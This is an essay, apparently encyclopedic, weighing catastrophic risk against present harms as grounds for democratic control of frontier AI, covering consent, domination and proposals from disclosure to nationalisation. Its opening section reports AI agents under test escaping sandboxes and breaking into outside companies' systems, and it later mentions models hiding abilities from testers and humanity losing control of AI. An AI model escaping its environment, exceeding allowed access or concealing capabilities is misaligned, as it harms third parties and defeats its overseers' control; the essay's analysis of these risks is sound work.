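# Catastrophic risk and present harms as grounds for democratic control of advanced AI

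## What is in dispute

Democratic control of artificial intelligence means that citizens, or people who answer to them, have binding power over the technology rather than just a chance to comment. A few companies now make most of the decisions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Industry produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford University figures cited in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026). Many people want to change this but disagree about why. Some argue that no company should expose everyone to a risk of catastrophe without public agreement. Others argue that the harms AI already does to workers, communities and users are the sounder reason for public power, and that warnings of human extinction weaken the case.

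The argument is several years old. A run of events in the summer and autumn of 2026 made it urgent.

### The events of 2026

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for people with little or no supervision. Developers test their agents' hacking ability in closed environments that should keep the agents from reaching anyone else's computers. In July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that agents under test had escaped such an environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Outside investigators put the number of agents involved at around 700 (Tuquero, 2026, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*). Hugging Face took days to detect the attack, and OpenAI took even longer to realise that its own agents were behind it.

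Other companies followed with their own disclosures. On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that its systems had hacked three outside companies earlier in the year and that nobody had noticed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company* (2026). Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its own, which its first search of 141,000 test transcripts had missed, according to Infosecurity Magazine. On 18 September it emerged that Google's Gemini model had got into three websites during a test in May, which The Straits Times covered in *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

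These cases differ in weight. Reuters, in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), traced the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors in which people had left a connection open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents found their own way out. Google said its model took the websites to be part of its test. None of the incidents came near a catastrophe, but they showed that capable agents will sometimes break into real systems to finish a task, and that their makers may learn of it late.

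On 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web gave the first-day count of signatories in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and by 2 August the software developer Simon Willison was quoting a figure of 1,324. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. In the full text, which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but left open when those tools should be used. Some news coverage, such as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), presented this narrower request as an appeal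 for a slowdown. A policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause".

Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the letter's wording, so the letter was not purely a revolt by staff. The signatories were also a small minority. A rough count that thezvi reproduces puts them at about 4 percent of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with the highest share, nearly 10 percent, at Anthropic.

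Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years in research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks; a self-improving version would design its own successors. By the next day his post had more than 115 million views. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there vested, and so had nothing to gain from talking up its value (he kept his stake in OpenAI). He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety so far. In his warning, he describes what his colleagues believe and predicts what competition will do to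 them, but he does not expose any particular wrongdoing.

Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed him up about what employees believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His own estimate of the chance was above 10 percent within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who runs another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

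Hubinger was talking about future systems. He considers the risk from existing models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. His figure is a personal judgement that no one can check, but it is not eccentric. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports it alongside a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. By the end of September, Amodei had called for a slower pace of development, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a bill to ban superintelligence.

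### Catastrophic risk, existential risk and present harms

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of major institutions. An example would be AI agents disabling a country's banks and hospitals for weeks. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer told Tuquero that agents "could bring institutions that people rely on to a halt". On 3 September, five state legislators also warned of danger to "the essential systems that keep our society running" if researchers cannot stop their models from going rogue (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

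Existential risk, the extreme case, is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The example that most worries people inside the companies is AI that builds better AI, faster than anyone can follow, until people can no longer correct it or switch it off. In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal describe how people might instead give up control voluntarily. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches or beats the median human at any cognitive function, and imagine one that governs better than people do. People would then hand it one decision after another, first enforcing rules, then writing them, and finally setting society's priorities. If they could never take those decisions back, the result would meet the definition of an existential catastrophe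 even if no one had died.

Estimates of the probability of "doom" are easily confused because people use the word differently. As Axios observed in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some of those who give estimates mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans and Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent is for "a catastrophic outcome", so the two are not directly comparable, although the numbers look similar.

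Present harms are those that AI already causes or is about to cause. Lazar and Pascal list discrimination, the exploitation of workers, online abuse, scams and mass surveillance as current harms, and job losses as a coming one. Where a company proposes to build a data centre, for example, the town's residents would have to live beside it whether or not anyone ever creates a superintelligence. Daly cites International Energy Agency figures showing that worldwide electricity demand from data centres rose 17 percent in 2025, while overall electricity demand rose 3 percent.

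One event can belong under more than one of these headings. The break-in at Hugging Face was a present harm, with a victim and stolen data, and it was also evidence about what more capable agents might do to a hospital or a bank. Much of the dispute is over which description should come first.

### The ladder of control

People who agree on the phrase "democratic control" often mean very different amounts of control by it. The proposals can be roughly ranked in six levels, from a right to information, which gives the least control, to ownership, which gives the most.

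The least demanding form of democratic control is disclosure, which requires developers to tell the public what they are building and what has gone wrong. Google's test incident happened in May, but the public did not learn of it until September. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, argued that the public and policymakers cannot make democratic decisions without the necessary information. Disclosure alone, however, does not give anyone the power to stop a developer.

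Independent inspection lets outsiders check what the companies disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, Landemore (2026) objects that the companies hire the evaluators and also set the risk thresholds that the evaluators apply. Rival firms therefore have little reason to trust the verdict, and rival governments have even less. The same objection holds for citizens, who did not choose the evaluators and cannot dismiss them.

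Legislation is the first level of control at which elected representatives decide what developers must do. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted safety laws for frontier AI, and the lawmakers behind those laws wrote the joint statement of 3 September. Licensing goes further by requiring developers to get permission for each new system. The Next Web reports that Amodei has suggested an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator, with the power to test frontier models and halt a dangerous release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a body that reviews models before launch. Both proposals assume that companies will keep building such models, and both put the public's veto at the end of the process.

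Some proposals would give the public a veto before development begins. Lazar and Pascal call for a democratic "greenlight", in which the public decides whether it wants AGI at all before anyone discusses guardrails for it. They cite human cloning as a technology whose development societies chose to hold back. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a similar statement, which asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The statement did not specify how the public would express its support. A referendum, a legislative vote, opinion polls and a citizens' assembly (people chosen by lot who hear evidence and deliberate) could easily produce different answers.

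Public ownership is the most extensive form of control proposed. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants to remove it from oligarchs' control. Lazar and Pascal prefer a milder form, a "public option", in which a publicly funded developer works alongside private ones.

This ladder ranks arrangements by how much power they take from the companies, not by who receives it. A nationalised laboratory that answered only to a president would be on the top rung, yet citizens might have less control over it than over a private firm under a well-drafted statute.

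Lazar and Pascal write that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because a company that consults the public still sets the agenda and decides where inputs are welcome. They expect the public interest and the return on investment to conflict in ordinary choices, such as how to source and filter training data.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) contains a more exact test, which measures how much decision-making power has passed from the company to a democratic process. Its example is a set of rules on how AI may persuade people. At the lowest level, the company writes the rules itself. At a higher level, a public process produces recommendations, and the company interprets them and decides which to carry out. Higher still, the results of the process are binding, and the company cannot veto them so long as they are feasible and within the remit. The difference appears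 only when the company and the public process disagree. For example, if a consultative panel of citizens concludes that a company should not train its next model, the company can train it anyway.

Much of the democratic language of 2026 fails this test. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for a brake without settling who would operate it. In November Amodei wrote of "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". Lovely (2026) answered in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that "no one voted for this". Days later, in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, Bolt (2026) reported that Amodei had admitted on *60 Minutes* that no one had elected him, and presented his reply as a case against letting voters decide. Amodei's two positions are consistent if he means that legislatures may regulate what companies have chosen to build. That is legislation or licensing, whereas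 Lovely is asking for something closer to prior approval.

Even elected officials have turned to the companies. Bores and colleagues urged the frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, open to third-party verification, because they thought the technology was likely to advance faster than government could respond. They said they did not see it as a replacement for public action. Such an agreement might well reduce the danger, but it would still be a private agreement that its parties could dissolve.

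### Two questions and four positions

Disputes about extinction and democracy tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether catastrophic risk justifies democratic control at all. A person might say no because the risk seems negligible, or might think the risk is serious but prefer to leave it to experts. The second is whether catastrophic risk is a better ground for public control than present harms are. Hubinger's estimate, if it is anywhere near right, bears heavily on the first question but does not settle the second. Someone could accept his 10 percent and still think that the case against surveillance or a polluting data centre rests on firmer evidence. Dismissing extinction as fantasy also gives no reason to leave AI to the companies.

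"Better" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an argument has more certain premises or that it persuades more voters and legislators, and an argument may do well by one measure and badly by the other.

Some, such as Torres (2026) in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, argue from consent that developers may not impose a risk of catastrophe on everyone without legitimate collective agreement. Others hold that documented present harms justify public control on their own, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. A third group thinks both concerns call for largely the same controls, so nobody has to decide which matters more. Advocates of resilience would strengthen society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm instead of controlling what companies may develop.

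Most critics of the extinction framing, the second of these camps, also want democratic control, though their position can be misread as a defence of the industry. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026), who disagrees with these critics about the risk, describes those on the left who organise against data centres and object to surveillance and to the treatment of data workers in poorer countries. They call the warnings "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps those who sell it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) attacks the story that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its builders can keep humanity safe from it, which would leave a public that believed it with nothing to decide. Daly uses the examples of schools and data centres to argue that teachers and residents should have a say.

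Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is the most powerful exception. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter, Zuckerberg complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". He and the data-centre campaigners reject the same warnings but want opposite things.

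## The argument that extinction risk requires public consent

A person who learns that the neighbours are storing explosives has a complaint before anything blows up. The consent argument makes the same complaint about frontier AI. It has four premises:

1. Developers of frontier AI impose a serious risk of death on everyone.
2. The people they expose have not agreed to it.
3. Private parties may impose such a risk only with collective authorisation, meaning a decision by some body entitled to act for the people exposed.
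4. No such body has given that authorisation.

If all four are true, developers must either obtain public authorisation or stop. The public could still authorise development, since the argument is only about who should decide.

Hardly anyone disputes the fourth premise, that the public has not agreed. A company might argue that the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois are a kind of permission, but those laws do not state what chance of extinction the legislatures would accept, and most of the people exposed to the risk live elsewhere. People disagree more about how serious the risk is and whether imposing it without authorisation is wrong.

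### The taxi and the bridge

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) contains the fullest recent version of the argument. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, asks readers to imagine that they are in a taxi with their two closest relatives and a bridge ahead has started to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström then compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was about to decide whether to release the GPT-5 model.

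Häggström notes three differences between the cases, and he thinks each gives Altman more reason for restraint than the taxi driver has. The passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable probability for a new AI model. Four lives are at stake in the taxi, compared with eight billion for AI. The driver also asked his passengers, while Altman has not asked the public. Häggström is surely right about this last difference. The other two are less clear-cut, because an unknown probability may be far below 1 percent as well as far above it, and a model that helps millions of people offers much more than five minutes saved.

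OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no catastrophe followed. That does not refute him, since taking a risk can be reckless even if no harm results. His historical example is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some physicists on the project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and judged this very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead although the people in charge did not know then, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not have ignited. Häggström finds a similar sentence in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed".

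He bases the first premise on three claims: that a machine could far exceed humans in the abilities needed to take over the world, that people may build one soon, and that its goals may differ from ours unless its makers ensure otherwise. He puts the current risk "well into the realm of double-digit percentages", but grants that others can contest this. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible can reject the argument at this premise.

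### How much risk is too much

No one can live without imposing some risk on others. Häggström observes that even crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global disaster, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. He would not have objected to GPT-5 if its chance of ending civilisation had been 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. So there must be a threshold above that at which the risk becomes objectionable.

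He tries one in a million. The expected number of deaths is the number of people exposed multiplied by the probability that they die:

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

This is "an awful lot of corpses", as he puts it, for the release of one product, but he does not treat the figure as decisive. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can lead to absurd decisions. Decision theorists trace this problem back to Pascal's wager and have not agreed on how to handle it. The problem fades as the probability rises. People don't need an unusual theory to take a 10 percent chance of death seriously, and some of the people building these systems give estimates of that size.

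A common way to increase the expected loss is to count everyone who would have been born later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that 10<sup>16</sup> people could yet live on Earth, which would make the expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk ten billion lives instead of 8,000. Häggström has some sympathy with longtermism, the view that such future lives carry great moral weight, but he now considers it an "impractical detour". People who reject longtermism can still oppose extinction risk because they do not want to be killed. The consent argument depends even less on future generations, because the people who have not given permission are alive now and could be asked.

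How much existential risk a person would accept is partly a matter of temperament. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this threshold the "Faust parameter" and defined it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that someone would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2 percent. The answers he had in mind included a quantum theory of gravity and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

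Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the risk of extinction above which a person would want AI development halted. The two thresholds can differ, since someone might accept a high risk of extinction to understand the universe but only a very low one for a better office assistant. Some readers also mistook Aaronson's 2 percent for a forecast, and he corrected them a few weeks later. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he then gave an actual forecast, also about 2 percent, of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and so favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

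A level of risk that seems tolerable for one AI release may be intolerable if it is accepted for every release. Häggström warns that if a 2 percent risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude and Gemini. If each release carries an independent 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. The accumulated risk is about 18 percent after 10 releases and just over 50 percent after 35. To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2 percent, each release could carry a risk of no more than about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,700.

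The total depends heavily on the assumption that the risks from each release are independent. If the whole danger came from a single unknown, such as whether a common training method produces hostile goals in any model above a certain size, the first release above that size would settle the matter, and the total could stay near 2 percent however many followed. But later models are also more capable, so a good record with weak systems is limited evidence about strong ones. Either way, limiting the risk of each release does not limit the total, which no single company controls.

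### Catastrophe and ordinary products

Governments regulate cars, medicines and toasters without asking whether the public consented to each one. They can do this because buyers of these products have protections that would fail if humanity went extinct.

People can usually decline to buy a product, but they cannot opt out of the risk from a dangerous AI that someone else releases. Regulators can recall a product after the first injuries, but nobody could correct a mistake that caused extinction. The prospect of lawsuits gives manufacturers a reason to take care in advance, and damages partly compensate the injured. The threat of liability cannot deter extinction, however, because no claimants or courts would remain. In a catastrophe short of extinction, the damages could far exceed everything the company owns.

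In a 2014 working paper, the philosophers Pak-Hang Wong, Tom Douglas and Julian Savulescu argued that the difficulties of compensation for geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, were less serious than many people believed. Their case assumes that there are survivors to compensate. Extinction would leave none, so any permission to risk it has to come beforehand.

These features also limit the scope of the consent argument. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the writer Andy Masley accepts that AI may impose "huge (including existential) risks that citizens never signed up for". He believes people have a democratic right to be protected from these risks, just as they should have a say in whether their neighbours own nuclear weapons. But he objects to people calling AI undemocratic merely because they dislike it. If half the population hates a product, a quarter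 is indifferent and a quarter likes it, he thinks the majority has no right to take it from the people who want it.

He distinguishes pluralist democracy, in which people with different values govern together without crushing one another, from a "homogenizing" kind in which the majority imposes its idea of the good life. His example is a town that is 80 percent Catholic and 10 percent Muslim. If residents may vote on everything that anyone builds there, the Muslims will probably not get their mosque, even though it endangers nobody. If someone wanted to build a laboratory that might kill everyone in town, however, the Catholic majority could stop it without imposing its religion on anyone.

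The distinction is sound, but it is hard to apply to an AI company, because the same firm sells a useful assistant and uses the proceeds to train a more capable one. Applied consistently, Masley's reasoning implies that the public could veto the next training run but not the sale of existing chatbots. He also believes data centres burden their neighbours no more than other industries do. Opponents of data centres dispute this. If they are right, some of what he treats as mere dislike is a complaint about harm.

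### From individual to collective consent

In medicine, a patient with no training can veto a treatment that several experts recommend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* contrasts this rule with political democracy, where the many decide together. The rule cannot simply be extended to a technology that affects everyone, because of a dilemma that Häggström cites from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If every affected person has a veto, one refusal stops any large project, and most of the technical progress behind modern wealth would have been impossible. Without a veto, some people bear the risk without having agreed to it, so they have not given informed consent.

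Geoengineering raises the same difficulty, since a government that sprayed reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would alter the climate for everyone. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* examines three possible models of consent. Explicit consent requires people to actually agree. This is practically impossible for a global project, and people who cannot opt out are hardly agreeing freely. Implied consent is inferred from what people have accepted in similar situations, such as the risks they run in the market. Hypothetical consent depends on what people would accept under suitable conditions, such as full information and fair bargaining. It is therefore easy to obtain, but a critic can fairly ask why an agreement that nobody made should bind anyone.

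Wong also found that people's choice of consent model tends to follow from their view of democracy. Those who think a decision is legitimate only if the people subject to it took part will insist on explicit consent. Those who trust elected representatives may be content with hypothetical consent to the institutions that decide. He does not choose between the two models. Other writers he discusses give up on informed consent and instead ask whether the decision came from a legitimate institution, one that represents everyone affected and respects their moral rights.

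Häggström similarly gives up the individual veto but denies that the companies may therefore do as they like. He asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent from the population at large", which he believes would take elections in which AI risk was central to the campaign and voters were well informed about it. He wrote that none of this existed in August 2025.

The choice of procedure can matter more than any argument about the technology. Suppose five people have Faust parameters of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 2 and 10 percent. If each has a veto, the group can accept no risk. Under majority rule it can accept up to 0.1 percent, because three of the five would agree to that and only two to anything higher. If the fifth person runs an AI company and decides alone, all five may face a 10 percent risk. Majority consent replaces the developer's threshold with something close to the median citizen's.

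Under this approach, a person who would accept no risk still has to bear a 0.1 percent risk, and calling the result "consent" can hide this. Wong distinguishes the legitimacy of a decision from the justification owed to each person it endangers, and a majority vote provides legitimacy more readily than it provides that justification. He also notes, citing another philosopher, that some things, such as slavery, are wrong even with consent. Public authorisation may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for such a gamble. Wong distinguishes consent from participation as well, because a vote on a finished proposal gives people no part in shaping the alternatives.

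A national vote would also leave out most of the people at risk, since a catastrophe would spread beyond the country that voted.

### Use, benefits and unknown odds

Defenders of the industry can reply that the public has already consented by using the products. ChatGPT had a hundred million sign-ups by early 2023, and Masley reports that about a quarter of Americans now say they use chatbots daily. This argument relies on implied consent and has the weaknesses that Wong identified. It assumes that people would apply the same values to a public decision as they act on in a market, and that those values stay the same as the technology changes. It also lets whoever interprets the behaviour decide what other people have agreed to.

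People who ask a chatbot to tidy up a letter have agreed, at most, to use that chatbot, not to let the company build a superintelligence. Many of them have never heard that the company intends to build one. Even if a billion users had knowingly accepted the risk, about seven billion other people would also be exposed to it.

A more serious reply is that going without AI would also cause harm. Aaronson's example is nuclear power. In his telling, campaigners in the 1970s and 1980s, certain that they were protecting humanity, made nuclear energy so expensive that the world burned more fossil fuel, which helped to bring about the climate crisis. He also points out that nobody authorised the printing press, electricity or the internet, and asks by what right anyone would take AI away now that people have seen what it can do. His comparison with the war on drugs suggests that enforcing a ban would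 do harm too.

The harm from delay can also be measured in expected deaths, as Häggström measures the risk. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI ended all death on the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, each hour of delay would mean almost 7,000 deaths. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction, with its 8,000 expected deaths, would then be worth taking to avoid a delay of little more than an hour. A 1 percent risk would be equivalent to sixteen months of deaths and a 10 percent risk to more than thirteen years. The case for delay therefore depends on how much danger it would remove, and citing the 8,000 deaths without a figure for the benefits of AI leaves the calculation incomplete. Häggström acknowledges this when he declines to say how large the benefit would have to be.

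But while these are reasons for the public to say yes, they do not entitle a company to answer on the public's behalf, particularly one that will profit if the answer is yes. People with a terminal illness may well have a much higher Faust parameter than healthy people with young children, and a fair procedure would have to include both.

In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue, writing about solar geoengineering, that consent is not absolute and that others may sometimes override a refusal. An AI developer could use this argument by claiming that only AI can rescue humanity from some other disaster. But someone must have asked for consent before the developer can override a refusal, and the developer would need to explain why it should be the one to do so.

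Developers also say that if they stopped, somebody less careful would carry on. Häggström thinks this explains much of the race but does not excuse it. He compares the companies to players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by betraying the other but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The defence has some merit, because a company that withdraws alone may reduce the danger very little. That makes rules binding every developer more attractive than an appeal to one chief executive's conscience. Häggström calls for strict regulation in the United States first and international agreements soon afterwards.

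A remaining objection is that nobody knows the probability, and that people could demand consent to anything if an unknown and perhaps negligible risk were enough to require it. Häggström replies that developers should bear the burden of proof and demonstrate that the risk is small before they release a model. He argues that their present tests cannot do this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and a model clever enough to be dangerous may also be clever enough to hide its abilities from its testers. Testing also requires the company to run the model before anyone knows whether it is safe. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which supports this last point.

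The same reply has a legal version. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the human right to life and the precautionary principle together oblige states to regulate AI's existential risk. Under this principle, familiar from environmental law, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious and irreversible harm. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute its exact contours. They also rely on general agreement that the risk is "non-zero", which is weak support because crossing a street carries a non-zero risk too, and they need the risk to be large enough to worry about. Even if they succeed, their argument supports public regulation but does not require public consent, because the duty falls on states, and a government could meet it by appointing a committee of experts.

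A third reply does not depend on how likely extinction is. In Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*, the philosopher Émile Torres imagines a neighbour, Tom, who does chemistry experiments in his flat. Tom mentions that his latest experiment might help to cure cancer, or might level the building. Torres calls the police, because Tom's statement is reason enough even though he could be lying or deluded. Torres doubts that AI will kill everyone and worries more about the harm it already does, but argues that people who believe their work might destroy humanity should not be doing it.

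This lets sceptics accept the argument, but it also changes the subject. The argument now shows that the developers are reckless given what they believe, not that anyone else is in danger. It also gives developers a reason to keep quiet about their fears, since Dario Amodei, who publishes his, would face the charge, while Mark Zuckerberg, who dismisses talk of doom, would escape it. Tom's remark most clearly justifies an inspection.

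### Risk as domination

Another argument is that the wrong lies in the developers' power rather than in the odds of extinction. Political philosophers in the republican tradition, most famously Philip Pettit, call a person dominated when someone else can interfere in that person's life at will, without having to answer for it. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could stop being kind at any time and the slave could do nothing about it.

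An AI company that can decide alone whether to expose everyone to a catastrophe dominates them, even if it is careful and the catastrophe never comes. A low estimate of the risk does not answer this complaint, which is about who could stop the company if the estimate rose. Consent alone is not a sufficient remedy, because it can be given once and then used to justify the company's actions for years. People escape domination only if they can keep challenging a decision and reverse it, so a referendum that permanently authorised superintelligence would leave them dominated even though they had consented.

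Domination alone does not explain why AI should need special treatment, because large employers and banks also hold power over people who did not choose them. Catastrophic risk differs because people cannot opt out of it and may have no later chance to object. An elected government is also open to the charge of domination if it accepts that risk on behalf of foreigners who cannot vote it out.

### The argument in public

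Campaigners began using a version of the argument soon after ChatGPT appeared. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its 31,810 listed signatories asked whether people should automate away all jobs or risk "loss of control of our civilization", and wrote that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

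The sentence states premise 3 almost exactly, but the remedy that followed had little to do with elections and gave citizens nothing to decide. The signatories wanted the laboratories themselves to pause and use the time to write shared safety rules with independent experts. Outside experts would audit and oversee those rules. Governments were to impose a moratorium only if the companies did not act quickly. The laboratories did not pause. The letter's demand that systems be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" placed the burden of proof where Häggström would later place it.

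The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* came closer to demanding public consent. It called for a ban that would be lifted only with scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in." The institute's website has since listed 134,015 signatures. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the signatories were the broadest group yet to sign a letter on AI safety. They ranged from Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist.

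They did not all read it the same way. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a republished version of the institute's announcement, quotes several of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", while his fellow computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also wanted the public to have a much stronger say. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, complained that no developer had been "asking humanity if this is OK". He added that the institute had asked, referring to an opinion poll, though a poll is a weak substitute for a public decision.

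Russell's reading leaves out half of the statement. The two conditions are joined by "and", so the public could still refuse a superintelligence that scientists had agreed was safe. The four-premise argument cannot justify that refusal, because once the risk of death is negligible, the first premise is false and the risk gives no reason to require permission. A right to refuse safe superintelligence needs another basis, most plausibly how thoroughly the technology would change people's lives.

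Häggström appeals to this too. He writes that even a success would probably "wreak havoc in every sector of the labor market", and that going ahead without clear democratic consent looks like an injustice. Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal rely on it more heavily. In both versions of their essay, from Harvard's Ash Center (2024) and Tech Policy Press (*Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*), they argue that a board of directors, however well-intentioned, cannot represent the societies whose course AGI would alter. This second argument would still apply if AGI were proven safe, but it is weaker than the first. Electricity and the internet transformed society without a vote, as Aaronson says, and few people think their inventors wronged anyone by that alone.

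Torres makes the case most angrily, calling the companies' conduct "a form of tyranny". Torres writes that if the head of a fertiliser company announced that a new compound might kill everyone in North America, the authorities would scramble to stop it. Torres also recalls that in 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a governing board, though OpenAI never held the elections. Altman said that if he were not involved, he would wonder why the people running OpenAI got to decide what happened to him.

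That broken promise supports Torres's argument better than some of the quotations in the essay do. Torres says Amodei gives a 25 percent chance that the technology kills everyone, but that figure is the top of Amodei's range for a catastrophic outcome of any kind. Torres also quotes Altman as saying that AI will probably "kill us all", but omits that the audience laughed and that it was unclear whether he was joking, as the earlier Truthdig essay reported.

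The essay also combines the two complaints that Masley separates. Torres objects that nobody consented to a gamble with human life and that the public dislikes chatbots and machine-made videos, and concludes that a company that respected democracy would shut down its research into more capable AI. A real risk of death might support that conclusion, but dislike of bad videos cannot do so by itself. Proof of safety would not satisfy Torres either, because Torres expects the human species to end even if the executives achieve what they consider success, in which people merge with machines or are replaced by them.

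By 2026 the question had reached general newspapers. In February, Daily Maverick's *When did the rest of us consent to AI?* argued to South African readers for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity. The article appeared after a summit in Delhi where the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that AI's future could not be left to "the whims of a few billionaires".

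## The argument that present harms are the better ground for public control

Within days of the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that it focused on the wrong dangers. In 2021 they had written a paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", their name for language models that use patterns in their training data to string words together without understanding them. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" from AI. They listed worker exploitation and "massive data theft", a surge in synthetic media that reproduces oppression and pollutes public information, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

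They agreed with the letter that unelected tech leaders should not make decisions about AI, and added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not make them either. They wanted to hear from people such as immigrants who face "digital border walls", workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering AI outputs, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers. They also wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce.

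The letter left citizens with nothing to decide. The reply did somewhat better, but a "say in this conversation" is only consultation, and the binding part of the programme was the regulation. Since 2023 the reply's authors and their allies have built a fuller case on five separate reasons.

### Known harms and known victims

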